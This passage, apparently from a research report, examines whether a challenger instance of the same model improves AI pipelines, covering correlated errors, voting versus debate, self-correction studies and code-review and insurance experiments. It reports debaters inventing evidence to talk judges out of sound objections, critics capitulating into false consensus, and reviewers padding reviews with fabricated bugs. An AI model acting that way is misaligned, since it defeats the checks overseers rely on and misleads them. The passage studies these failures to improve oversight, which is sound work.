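The experiment covered one small task, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the later work in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much. Instances of one model have the same training, whereas the students had different teachers and habits, so the instances are likely to share more errors than the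 students did.

### The ceiling on adding challengers

If one challenger misses too many errors, adding more can help only up to a limit. Suppose a share s of the investigator's errors comes from misconceptions that every instance of the model holds. No instance will object to these errors, so the catch rate cannot exceed 1 − s with any number of challengers.

The false alarms have no such limit. Let s be 0.4, and let each challenger independently catch 70% of the remaining errors and raise a false alarm on 10% of correct drafts. Any one flag reopens a draft. With the earlier repair and break rates and an investigator at 92% accuracy, the results are as follows:

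| Challengers | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts flagged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 10% | +0.8 points |
| 2 | 55% | 19% | 0 |
| 3 | 58% | 27% | −1.3 points |

Adding a second challenger already cancels the benefit of the first. Real challengers running on the same model would probably raise some of the same false alarms, which would reduce the loss, but they would also miss more of the same errors.

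Majority voting avoids the pile-up of false alarms and meets a ceiling of its own. In the earlier example, with 80% of items easy and 20% hard, the share of items on which most instances are wrong changes like this:

| Instances voting | If errors were independent | With easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| Very many | 0% | 20% |

Voting corrects the few errors on the easy items. On the hard ones, where each instance is wrong four times out of five, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee derived the error rate that voting approaches as versions are added, which is the share of inputs on which more than half the population of versions fails (plus half the share on which exactly half fails). They also gave cases like this one in which a moderate number of versions does better than a large number.

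In these figures, a vote is lost whenever most instances are wrong. But if the wrong instances give several different answers, a correct minority can still be the largest group. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote is almost sure to succeed if the correct answer is the most likely one, even when its probability is well below a half. A shared misconception violates that condition because it makes a wrong answer the most likely one.

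A common shorthand for all this is the effective number of independent voters. If each pair of n voters has error correlation ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

In the example ρ is about 0.56, so five instances count as roughly 1.5 independent voters, and adding more instances never raises that above 1.8. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI systems reason, credit this result to Ladha (1992) and call the use of a single average correlation a design approximation. The formula describes how much averaging reduces variation in the answer, which can still be wrong. In the table, a vote among a very large number of instances is no more accurate than one instance.

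### How many approvals to require

A pipeline with several challengers also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study rules that accept a proposal if at least k of n agents approve it. Unanimity (k = n) stops the most bad proposals and blocks the most good ones, while accepting on a single approval does the reverse. The best k depends on

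κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of accepting one) / (share of good proposals × cost of rejecting one).

As κ rises, the best threshold stays the same or becomes stricter. If 8% of drafts are wrong and passing a wrong one is ten times as bad as blocking a correct one, κ is about 0.87. If it is a hundred times as bad, κ is 8.7, and the pipeline should require more approvals.

Shared errors weaken every such rule. If three challengers each miss 40% of wrong drafts, they unanimously approve 6.4% of those drafts when their errors are independent, but 40% when they always miss the same ones. Li and Hai prove that as the correlation approaches 1, any threshold gives the same result as a single agent. They also note that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than expected if agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because unanimity then often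 results from a shared blind spot.

To test the theory, Li and Hai had 28 models judge facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items and chose thresholds for the other half. Simple majority had a loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing k by cost, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for the correlations reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from choosing k by cost. Repeated samples from one model had a correlation close to 1, so a designer with several same-model challengers probably gains little by adjusting k and more by deciding how strong a single objection has to be.

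### Why talking may not help

Unlike voting, open debate lets the instances influence each other. In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, however, the correct instances do not, on average, persuade the rest.

Each agent's belief works like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a colour at random, in proportion to the mix. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers they read are correct, so each urn then holds an average of six correct balls out of ten, which is still 60%. Chance in the first round can move all the agents towards or away from the correct answer, but their expected belief in it never changes, which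 makes the process a martingale.

The exchange can even make a later vote less accurate. In this example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their votes are now correlated because the same lucky or unlucky round influenced them all.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that agents respond to each other's answers and not to the reasons, give every answer equal weight, and listen to agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as they are. Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups of different kinds of agents. A measure of the group's collective belief still does not change in expectation, so mixing models does not by itself make debate help on average. Debate does help on average if something biases the updates towards correct answers, for example if agents that have found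 the correct answer always keep it. The paper's experiments, which compare debate with voting on real models, largely agree with the theory.

A challenger breaks the assumption about reasons because it sends an argument as well as a vote. That alone does not make the investigator more likely to move toward the right answer than away from it, since a fluent argument for a wrong answer moves the investigator toward that answer.

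Chang and Chang give a similar warning, starting from Aumann's 1976 proof that people with the same prior (the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence) must agree once their current opinions are common knowledge. Later work showed that if they keep exchanging honest opinions, they agree after a finite number of rounds, whether or not the claim is true. If instances of one model resemble people with a common prior, they would eventually agree either way, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. The debate figures from Sedoc and colleagues' science test imply that consensus was only about 1.2 times as likely on a correct answer as on a wrong one.

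Extending Aumann's result from people to language models is, as Chang and Chang put it, "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". Instances do not update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and some of their agreement may be mere politeness, so their agreement is even less informative. Chang and Chang therefore rely on the record of audited evidence that the exchange produced. One measure they propose is the share of total belief change that coincided with a new entry in that record. If an investigator's confidence in a cause falls from 80% to 20% when the challenger cites a log, and then to 10% after further discussion with no new entry, the share is 60 out of 70 points, or about 86%.

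### What new evidence changes

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) state in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that a message can help an ideal judge only if it carries information about the correct answer beyond what the judge already has. In the ticket shop case, suppose the adjudicator assigns an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, to the theory that the software release caused the outage. It then receives a finding that the errors began before the release. If such a finding is 20 times as likely if the release did not cause the outage, the odds become 4 to 20, and the probability falls to about 17%. If the challenger produces only a statement that the release theory looks weak, and would have produced it whether or not the theory was true, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

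Debaters' incentives can make their messages uninformative. Chen and colleagues show that if debaters care only about winning, they can settle into a pattern where what they say is unrelated to the truth, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. If they care only about agreeing, they drop disagreements that might have changed the verdict. Under a third protocol, debaters are asked to supply missing evidence and concede sound points. This protocol performs best in theory, but partly because Chen and colleagues define competition's performance by its worst stable outcome and that of the other two protocols by their best. They acknowledge that competitive debate has been informative in some experiments.

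New evidence weakens each of the earlier arguments. In the urn model, agents no longer give every answer equal weight, because a log line that contradicts a claim can outweigh four votes for it. The common-prior theorem still holds and the instances still come to agree, but their agreement now depends on evidence that would probably have been different if the claim were false. The ceiling can also move, because an error caused by a false belief about when the server failed belongs to the shared part s only until someone opens the log.

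Even when the roles can consult evidence, they still share the same weights. One model decides which logs to open, and if every instance misreads a certain kind of entry, the challenger will make the same mistake as the investigator.

### Checking can be easier than producing

A language model can have all the premises and still not have drawn the conclusion, so a challenger that draws it contributes something useful without any new evidence. An ideal judge would learn nothing from being shown an arithmetic slip in a draft it had already read, because it sees at once everything that follows from what it knows.

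The best reply to the pessimistic arguments is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, producing and checking are different methods, so an item that is hard to produce can be easy to check, even when the same model does both.

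Complexity theory has a version of this claim. Chang and Chang cite a proof by Irving and colleagues (2018) that if two debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time, and theorists believe that such a judge could not solve many of them alone. The proof assumes perfect play and a precisely specified judge, and Chang and Chang caution that it does not cover ordinary discussion between language models.

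Checking has the greatest advantage over producing for errors of search and calculation, where the draft contains something definite to test. The challenger can run the code or redo the sum, and a correct draft will usually pass, which also keeps false alarms low. If the model has learned a fact wrongly, checking it from memory is no easier than producing it and fails on the same items, because both rely on the same memory. Claims of completeness are also difficult to check. To confirm that nothing else changed before the ticket shop's outage, the challenger has to search for other changes itself, and it will tend to look in the same places as the investigator.

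## Experiments that give the simpler method equal compute

Suppose a pipeline makes six model calls to answer a question and is more accurate than a single call to the same model. The roles may have caught errors, or the extra calls alone may have improved accuracy. To find out which, an experimenter can give the simpler method six calls too, for instance by asking the question in six fresh contexts and taking the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency, and it involves no criticism. If it is as accurate as the pipeline, the pipeline's objections improved accuracy no more than repetition did.

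Researchers can equalize compute by matching the number of calls, tokens or thinking tokens. Calls are the easiest to count, but a call late in a debate uses more compute because its prompt contains all the earlier answers. Counting tokens corrects for this. Studies of reasoning models sometimes count only thinking tokens, which the model generates before it answers. A pipeline can match the simpler method on one of these measures and use several times as much on another.

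### When the answer key runs the loop

Some early evidence for self-correction had a more basic flaw. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated experiments in which a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. The original experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model was right, so reviewing could fix a wrong answer but could never change a correct one.

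With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Random guessing would have achieved almost the same gain. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random picks from the other four, with two tries and the same answer key, would have reached about 88%.

Without the answer key, one round of self-review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them. Accuracy fell less on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Two rounds of self-review lowered GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change, it was more likely to turn a correct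 answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

A reviewer can also seem more useful than it is when it gets fuller instructions than the writer. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues used the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The reviewer had mostly been passing on instructions that the writer should have had from the start. The same could happen in any pipeline whose challenger gets a better description of the task than its investigator.

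A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it. The models in these studies are long out of date, and developers have since trained reasoning models to check their own work, but any new pipeline can repeat the same methodological faults.

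### Debate against a vote

Huang and colleagues also repeated the open debate of Du and colleagues, with three instances of GPT-3.5, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of the original 100:

| Responses per problem | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | n/a |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Du and colleagues had compared their debate with a vote among three answers, and debate still beats that vote by half a point. But it trails a vote that uses as many responses as the debate by more than five points. The second round of debate used three more responses per problem and didn't improve accuracy, while adding three more answers to the vote improved it by nearly three points.

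Smit and colleagues (2024) similarly found that, on medical benchmarks, debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) thought medical questions alone were too narrow a basis and ran a much broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, using four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debate had a budget of about six calls, while the main baseline was a single call with the instruction "Let's think step by step".

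Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, no debate method significantly beat the single call in more than a fifth of them. A vote usually did better than the single call. Perhaps the most relevant of the five debate methods is the "tit for tat" design from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*, because one instance, the "devil", is assigned to oppose the other. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored below the single call on all nine benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 51.9%, compared with 72.9% for the single call.

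Debate looked much better in the original papers because many of them had compared it with a model that gives its answer without step-by-step reasoning. Against that weaker baseline, Zhang and colleagues found debate ahead in 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini, much as the earlier papers had reported.

Debate did win on some benchmarks. Two of the methods scored 75.4% and 75.9% on MATH, compared with 74.0% for a vote. AgentVerse, which chooses roles to suit the task and has a verifier decide how to proceed, solved 85.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 78.1% for the single call. HumanEval has no voting result because programs that do the same thing rarely have identical text. But AgentVerse did worse than the single call on MBPP, the other programming benchmark, so its success on HumanEval may not extend even to similar tasks.

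The experiments that accompany Choi and colleagues' urn model are often cited as evidence for voting over debate, and on average voting did score higher. With five instances of Qwen2.5-7B, a vote averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks and the best debate variant averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The debates also used more compute. Two rounds in which every instance reads every other take fifteen responses, compared with five for the vote.

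However, the Qwen average depends heavily on one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%, probably because arithmetic errors produce many different wrong answers, so the right one gets the most votes. Without that benchmark, both methods average about 73%. Debate was one to three points ahead on medicine, formal logic, common-sense questions and predicting which of two replies people prefer. With Llama, the vote was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks. Qwen's debate average fell with more rounds, to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

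### Debate about whether an answer is wrong

In all these tests, the system has to produce an answer. Chen and colleagues instead had the system read an older model's response and decide whether it contained an error, which is closer to a challenger's task. In one part of their benchmark, the responses are mathematics problems that GPT-4 wrote to meet a list of requirements. The published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini, working alone, flagged about 98% of the faulty problems, and that about 66% of the problems it flagged were faulty.

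GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B then argued opposite sides before a judge, which was also GPT-4o-mini. The share of faulty responses flagged fell to about 64%, and about 67% of the flags were right. Debate therefore caught a third fewer faulty responses, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The transcripts contain invented evidence and overconfident claims, and a debater defending a faulty response can use both to talk the judge out of a sound objection. An investigator told to win the exchange could talk its challenger out of one in the same way.

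Their collaborative protocol, which asks debaters for missing evidence, flagged every faulty response in this part of the benchmark, though more than a third of its flags were still wrong. Averaged over three parts of the benchmark and ten runs, it scored 83.5 on a measure that gives catches more weight than false alarms, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 62.1 for the competitive debate. It also beat a vote among fourteen samples from one model that used the same number of tokens. But the protocol always paired two different models, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the models making different errors, so this is weak evidence that giving one model two roles helps.

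On GSM8K, with sixteen calls for every method, the choice of debate protocol affected accuracy more than whether to debate at all. A single small model scored 90.8%, collaborative debate 90.6%, consensus-seeking debate 87.8% and competitive debate 56.4%.

### Teams on longer tasks

A team of agents has little work to divide when the task is a short question. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, looked at 15 datasets that go beyond short questions to include software projects, travel planning and financial analysis. They also reran some well-known systems on a newer model. MetaGPT, a role pipeline, originally raised ChatGPT's score on HumanEval from 67.0% to 87.7%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 90.2% to 93.2%. The gain from debate on GSM8K shrank from eight points to less than one.

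The single agent did not get extra compute in these comparisons, so even the small gains that remain may come from the team's additional tokens. On GSM8K, the debating team wrote about 13 times as many tokens as the single agent and read about 35 times as many. Gao and colleagues point to AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, as the exception where teams stayed consistently ahead. There the team wrote 11 times as many tokens and read 220 times as many, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single agent with the same number of tokens would have caught up.

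Two of their case studies show how a team can fail a problem it could have solved. In a programming task, a reviewer kept listing corner cases (an empty string, a string of spaces, a string ending in a space) until the programmer, trying to handle them all, produced code that failed. The objections were in effect false alarms, even if each sounded reasonable. In a mathematics problem, one solver found the correct answer, 55. A summariser then reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver decided it had misread the question and answered 28.

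Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the budget fixed in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team and a single agent had the same maximum number of steps in total, so the single agent got more rounds than each agent in a team.

Using a team changed performance by an average of only −0.3% in relative terms, but individual results varied widely. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. One instance could read regulatory news while another went through company filings, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and every team did worse, with the worst scoring 17.0%. To make a wall in the game, an agent looks up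 the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On real software bugs, the single agent solved 52.2% and the teams solved between 44.4% and 51.1%.

Kim and colleagues fit a statistical model to these results and derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations held out from the fit, so the exact threshold is not very reliable. The general pattern is consistent with the earlier break-even arithmetic.

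They also report that a coordinator that checks the others' work reduces "error amplification", an estimate of the extra work that arises when coordination fails, from 17.2 to 4.4. This is weaker evidence for a checking role than it appears, because teams still failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the amplification measure did not significantly predict performance once the statistical model included the other factors. Although steps were equal, teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than the single agent, depending on the design, so the large gain in finance did not come from a strictly equal-compute comparison.

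### Models that already check themselves

Reasoning models already raise objections to their own drafts, so splitting the same amount of thinking among several instances should gain little.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Because the messages depend on Y only through C,

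I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. The inequality no longer favours the single agent if it uses its context badly, and it does not cover a challenger that opens a log the investigator never read, since the contents of that log are not in C.

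In the experiments, the total number of thinking tokens had the same upper limit for every design. Two benchmarks posed questions whose answers require several linked facts, and four models took part: Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. One of the team designs gave the question to two solvers, an instance that extracts the relevant facts and a "Skeptic" that points out possible pitfalls, and then combined their outputs. Average accuracy was as follows:

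| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Roles with a Skeptic | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because that is too few for useful reasoning in any design. The single agent is ahead at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 the difference almost disappears, though the single agent uses far fewer tokens than the limit allows. These reasoning models therefore show the older pattern in a milder form. With a high token limit, a team is no longer much less accurate than a single agent, but on average it is not more accurate either.

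Debate had its best results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark. At a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. However, a single agent told to first list ambiguities in the question and choose between interpretations scored 45.5%, so a longer prompt to one instance gave most of debate's advantage.

A pipeline of successive steps also beat the single agent on Qwen3 when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the input with random ones. At 30%, the single agent was still ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences to an intact text narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. An investigator working from garbled or misleading records may therefore gain more from a second pass than one with clean evidence.

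The models in this test date from 2025, and later ones reason better. When Tran and Kiela compared successive versions of Gemini with no limit on thinking, both the single agent and the pipeline improved with newer versions, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. But their main baseline is one long answer, so they do not show how a role pipeline compares with a vote among several long answers.

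### Debating only the doubtful answers

If debate corrects some answers and spoils others, it makes sense to reserve it for answers that are probably wrong. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) first measured both effects with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the "tit for tat" design on every question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debate changed 11.9% of all answers from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong, so it corrected about half of the wrong answers and spoiled about 9% of the right ones. At those rates, debate would stop helping once the single agent was right on about 86% of questions. The single agent was right on 76.6%, so debate raised accuracy.

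Their system, iMAD, begins with one call in which the model gives an answer, argues for a plausible alternative and states its confidence in each. A small classifier then uses 41 features of this text, such as hedging words, to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues did not rely on stated confidence alone because the model was often very confident in wrong answers. They trained the classifier on two other datasets, so its training data included no test questions.

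| Benchmark | One answer | Vote among five | Debate on every question | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% (653 tokens) | 77.3% (3,482) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| MMLU, exam questions | 86.8% (764) | 88.2% (3,772) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 74.5% (3,622) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) |

On MedQA, iMAD matched the accuracy of full debate using a third of the tokens. It started a debate on only 13.5% of questions. The first answer was wrong on about 60% of those, compared with 23% of all questions, so each debate had a much better chance of correcting an error and much less chance of overturning a correct answer.

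These results favour debate more than those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same debate design, and weak baselines may be part of the reason. Fan and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero by default. If they did so for the vote as well, its five answers would have been nearly identical, and voting would have corrected few errors. The single agent's 71.3% on GSM8K also looks too low, since Gao and colleagues measured 93.8% for the same model. A limit of 512 tokens per output may have cut some solutions short. The MedQA and MMLU figures are more reliable evidence for selective debate than the large gain on GSM8K.

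The classifier tends to miss mistakes that are stated fluently and confidently. On MMLU, it skipped a debate that would have corrected the answer on 3.5% of questions, and started a debate that did correct the answer on 3.4%. Many of these questions are short and factual, and a wrong answer recalled from memory shows few signs of hesitation. A pipeline that calls its challenger only when the investigator sounds unsure would miss the same kind of mistake, probably including many misconceptions that all instances of the model share.

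### A vote among investigations

Voting is a hard baseline to beat on questions with a short answer, but many investigations do not end in one. Six runs of the ticket shop case would produce six differently worded reports, and another instance would have to decide which of them agree. A vote also produces no objection to check, so someone who needs to know why a conclusion is doubtful learns less from a four-to-two vote than from one log line that contradicts the conclusion.

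Most of these experiments also tested open debate or plain self-correction rather than a structured challenger. In Tran and Kiela's test, the Skeptic comments on the question and never sees a draft. None of the experiments combined a challenger that had a finished draft and a budget for searching the records with a rule that the investigator must answer each objection with evidence.

The equal-compute baseline for such a challenger would be a single investigator with the same extra tokens and tool calls. In the ticket shop case, that investigator might have opened the server log itself, or it might have used the extra compute to collect more support for the theory that the release was to blame. Kim and colleagues come closest to this comparison, since their single agent has tools and receives the extra rounds. But their teams mainly divide the work or pool their findings, and no member has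 the sole job of attacking a finished conclusion.

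## Experiments that add a challenger to a pipeline

The most direct way to find out whether a challenger catches errors is to run a pipeline with and without one on the same tasks. Two 2026 studies, one in programming and one in insurance, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. Both found gains, but in both the pipeline with the challenger also used more compute, which may explain part of the improvement.

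### A reviewer and a critic of the reviewer

In Qiu and Gill's protocol, Adversarial Review, a main agent writes a program and a reviewer in a fresh context lists its bugs. A critic, also in a fresh context, reads the task, the program and the review, then judges whether each listed bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer is the usual kind of challenger, and the critic is a second one that mainly challenges the review.

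The protocol has two loops. In the inner loop, the reviewer and the critic exchange text for at most five rounds until they agree on one review. Nobody edits the program during this loop. In the outer loop, the main agent fixes the flaws listed in the agreed review, and the new version goes through another inner loop. The process ends when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and the critic agrees at once.

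Qiu and Gill tried six methods on 105 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition-style programming problems, 57 of them rated hard:

| Method | Tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 77% | 35 of 57 | 1 |
| Self-refinement | 77% | 35 of 57 | 1 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 of 57 | 2 |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 34 of 57 | 3 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 of 57 | 5 |
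| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 of 57 | 3 |

MARS (Multi-Agent Review System) is an earlier design in which three reviewers work in parallel without reading each other's reviews. Each accepts or rejects the program, rates its own confidence and lists errors. A meta-reviewer, instructed not to count votes, then weighs their reasons and tells the author what to change. The paper gives MARS a pass rate of 85% in one passage and 82% in the results table. The 82% figure fits the five-point lead over MARS that Qiu and Gill report.

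In the simplest kind of challenger setup, a fresh instance of the same model reads the finished program and the author revises it once. The rows for one and two reviewers show that one reviewer did not change the pass rate, and adding a second independent reviewer did not help either. Qiu and Gill suggest that a lone reviewer is erratic, sometimes approving everything and sometimes listing trivial points. That explanation seems incomplete, because two reviewers should then have done somewhat better than one.

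The gain from adding the critic is less certain than it looks. The difference between 77% and 87% is ten tasks. If the two sets of results were separate samples, that would be a little under two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance), and the lead over MARS would be about one. Every method attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison could show whether chance is a reasonable explanation, but the published totals don't show which tasks each method passed. They fit a case where Adversarial Review passed ten tasks that plain generation failed and lost none, which would be hard to attribute to chance. They also fit a case where it gained twenty and lost ten, which chance could reasonably explain.

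It is also unclear what produced the gain. Qiu and Gill write that removing the critic turns their protocol into the one-reviewer method, but the one-reviewer method in their experiment also lacked the outer loop. Its author edited the program only once, as did the author in the two-reviewer method. MARS allowed two rounds of review and revision, and Adversarial Review continued until a version passed. The two methods that beat plain generation were the two in which a reviewer checked the program again after an edit. The reviews probably did catch errors, since more edits would not help if the reviews were worthless. But a single reviewer who rechecked each new version might have done as well without a critic.

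### Agreement without evidence

To judge the reviews themselves, Qiu and Gill ran the inner loop alone on 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Another model, GPT-5.2, matched each method's comments with human reviewers' comments. The F1 score combines the share of a method's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

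Two reviewers scored 0.503, MARS 0.501 and one reviewer 0.495. On this task, adding a critic to challenge the single reviewer made the reviews worse, lowering the score from 0.495 to 0.457, the lowest of the four.

For example, in one case the reviewer found a real bug and added two or three hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. A formatting step turned each point into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 marked three of the five comments as fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved the change, and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic backed down, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never communicate with each other, caught the bug.

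Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The inner loop ends when the two instances agree, which happens fastest when one gives in to the other.

Their remedy was the earlier rule on objections with and without evidence. It gave the critic three verdicts instead of two: agreement, disagreement with cited code, and a concern it could not yet support. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of all, with no change to the number of roles or the connections between them.

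The new prompts seem better suited to the second failure than the first. The reviewer must now include any bug the critic adds, which would have kept the lost bug but would also let in invented ones. The reviewer must also keep every point the critic accepts, so the review would still be padded if the critic kept accepting hedged concerns instead of using the third verdict to demand evidence.

Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after reading failures from these 100 pull requests, then scored the new version on the same 100. They do not mention any held-out cases. The risk of overfitting is modest because they changed the prompts only once and the new rule is general. Still, the score of 0.533 is probably a little too high, and the lead over two reviewers is only 0.03. They did not revise the prompts for the other methods, and a single reviewer might also have improved if told to cite code for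 each bug or drop it.

### Real repairs at several times the cost

The third test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent has to find the fault and change the code so that hidden tests pass. Claude Code followed each protocol from written instructions, without an outside program to enforce the steps. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% of the problems, MARS 72.6% and plain Claude Code 71.6%. The test used the older version with two verdicts, so these figures don't measure the effect of the rule that improved the reviews.

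Adversarial Review solved 18 more problems than plain Claude Code, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are treated as separate samples. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Its instructions also required a written plan with the root cause, alternatives and risks, and a full review of that plan before any coding, while the plain agent received the problem and some general rules. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing the plan down rather than from criticism.

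Individual cases show that the critic can help or hurt. In matplotlib, a plotting library, clearing a chart also erased settings that should have survived. Plain Claude Code and MARS wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines that restored the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The main agent then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that kept the settings from being erased, and it passed. This is the clearest example in the study of one instance catching an error that other instances of the same model had made.

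The opposite happened in astropy, an astronomy library, where the task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. The plain agent did this in 24 lines and passed. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was out of scope. The reviewer and critic both treated a reasonable question as a bug, and the main agent rewrote more code than necessary and broke something.

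### A critic for insurance decisions

Roy and Singh tested a more conventional pair. One agent reads an application for commercial insurance and recommends accepting it, declining it or referring it to someone else. A critic then challenges the recommendation, the agent revises it once, and a human underwriter decides. Experienced underwriters had agreed on the decision for each of the 500 curated test cases.

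| | Agent alone | Agent and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Key risk factors found | 88% | 95% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

Accuracy rose from 85% to 93% on the 150 complex cases, from 93% to 97% on the 250 medium ones, and from 98% to 99% on the 100 simple ones. On the simple cases, the critic read 100 recommendations and the gain was one case.

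For example, the critic found a contradiction in a restaurant's application. The form said that the restaurant served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. The agent had both documents and still recommended the standard rate. The critic compared them and objected, and the agent then made its offer conditional on resolving the discrepancy. In another case, neither role realised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule. A second reading can correct a failure to compare two documents, but the missed rule looks more like a gap in knowledge that both instances shared.

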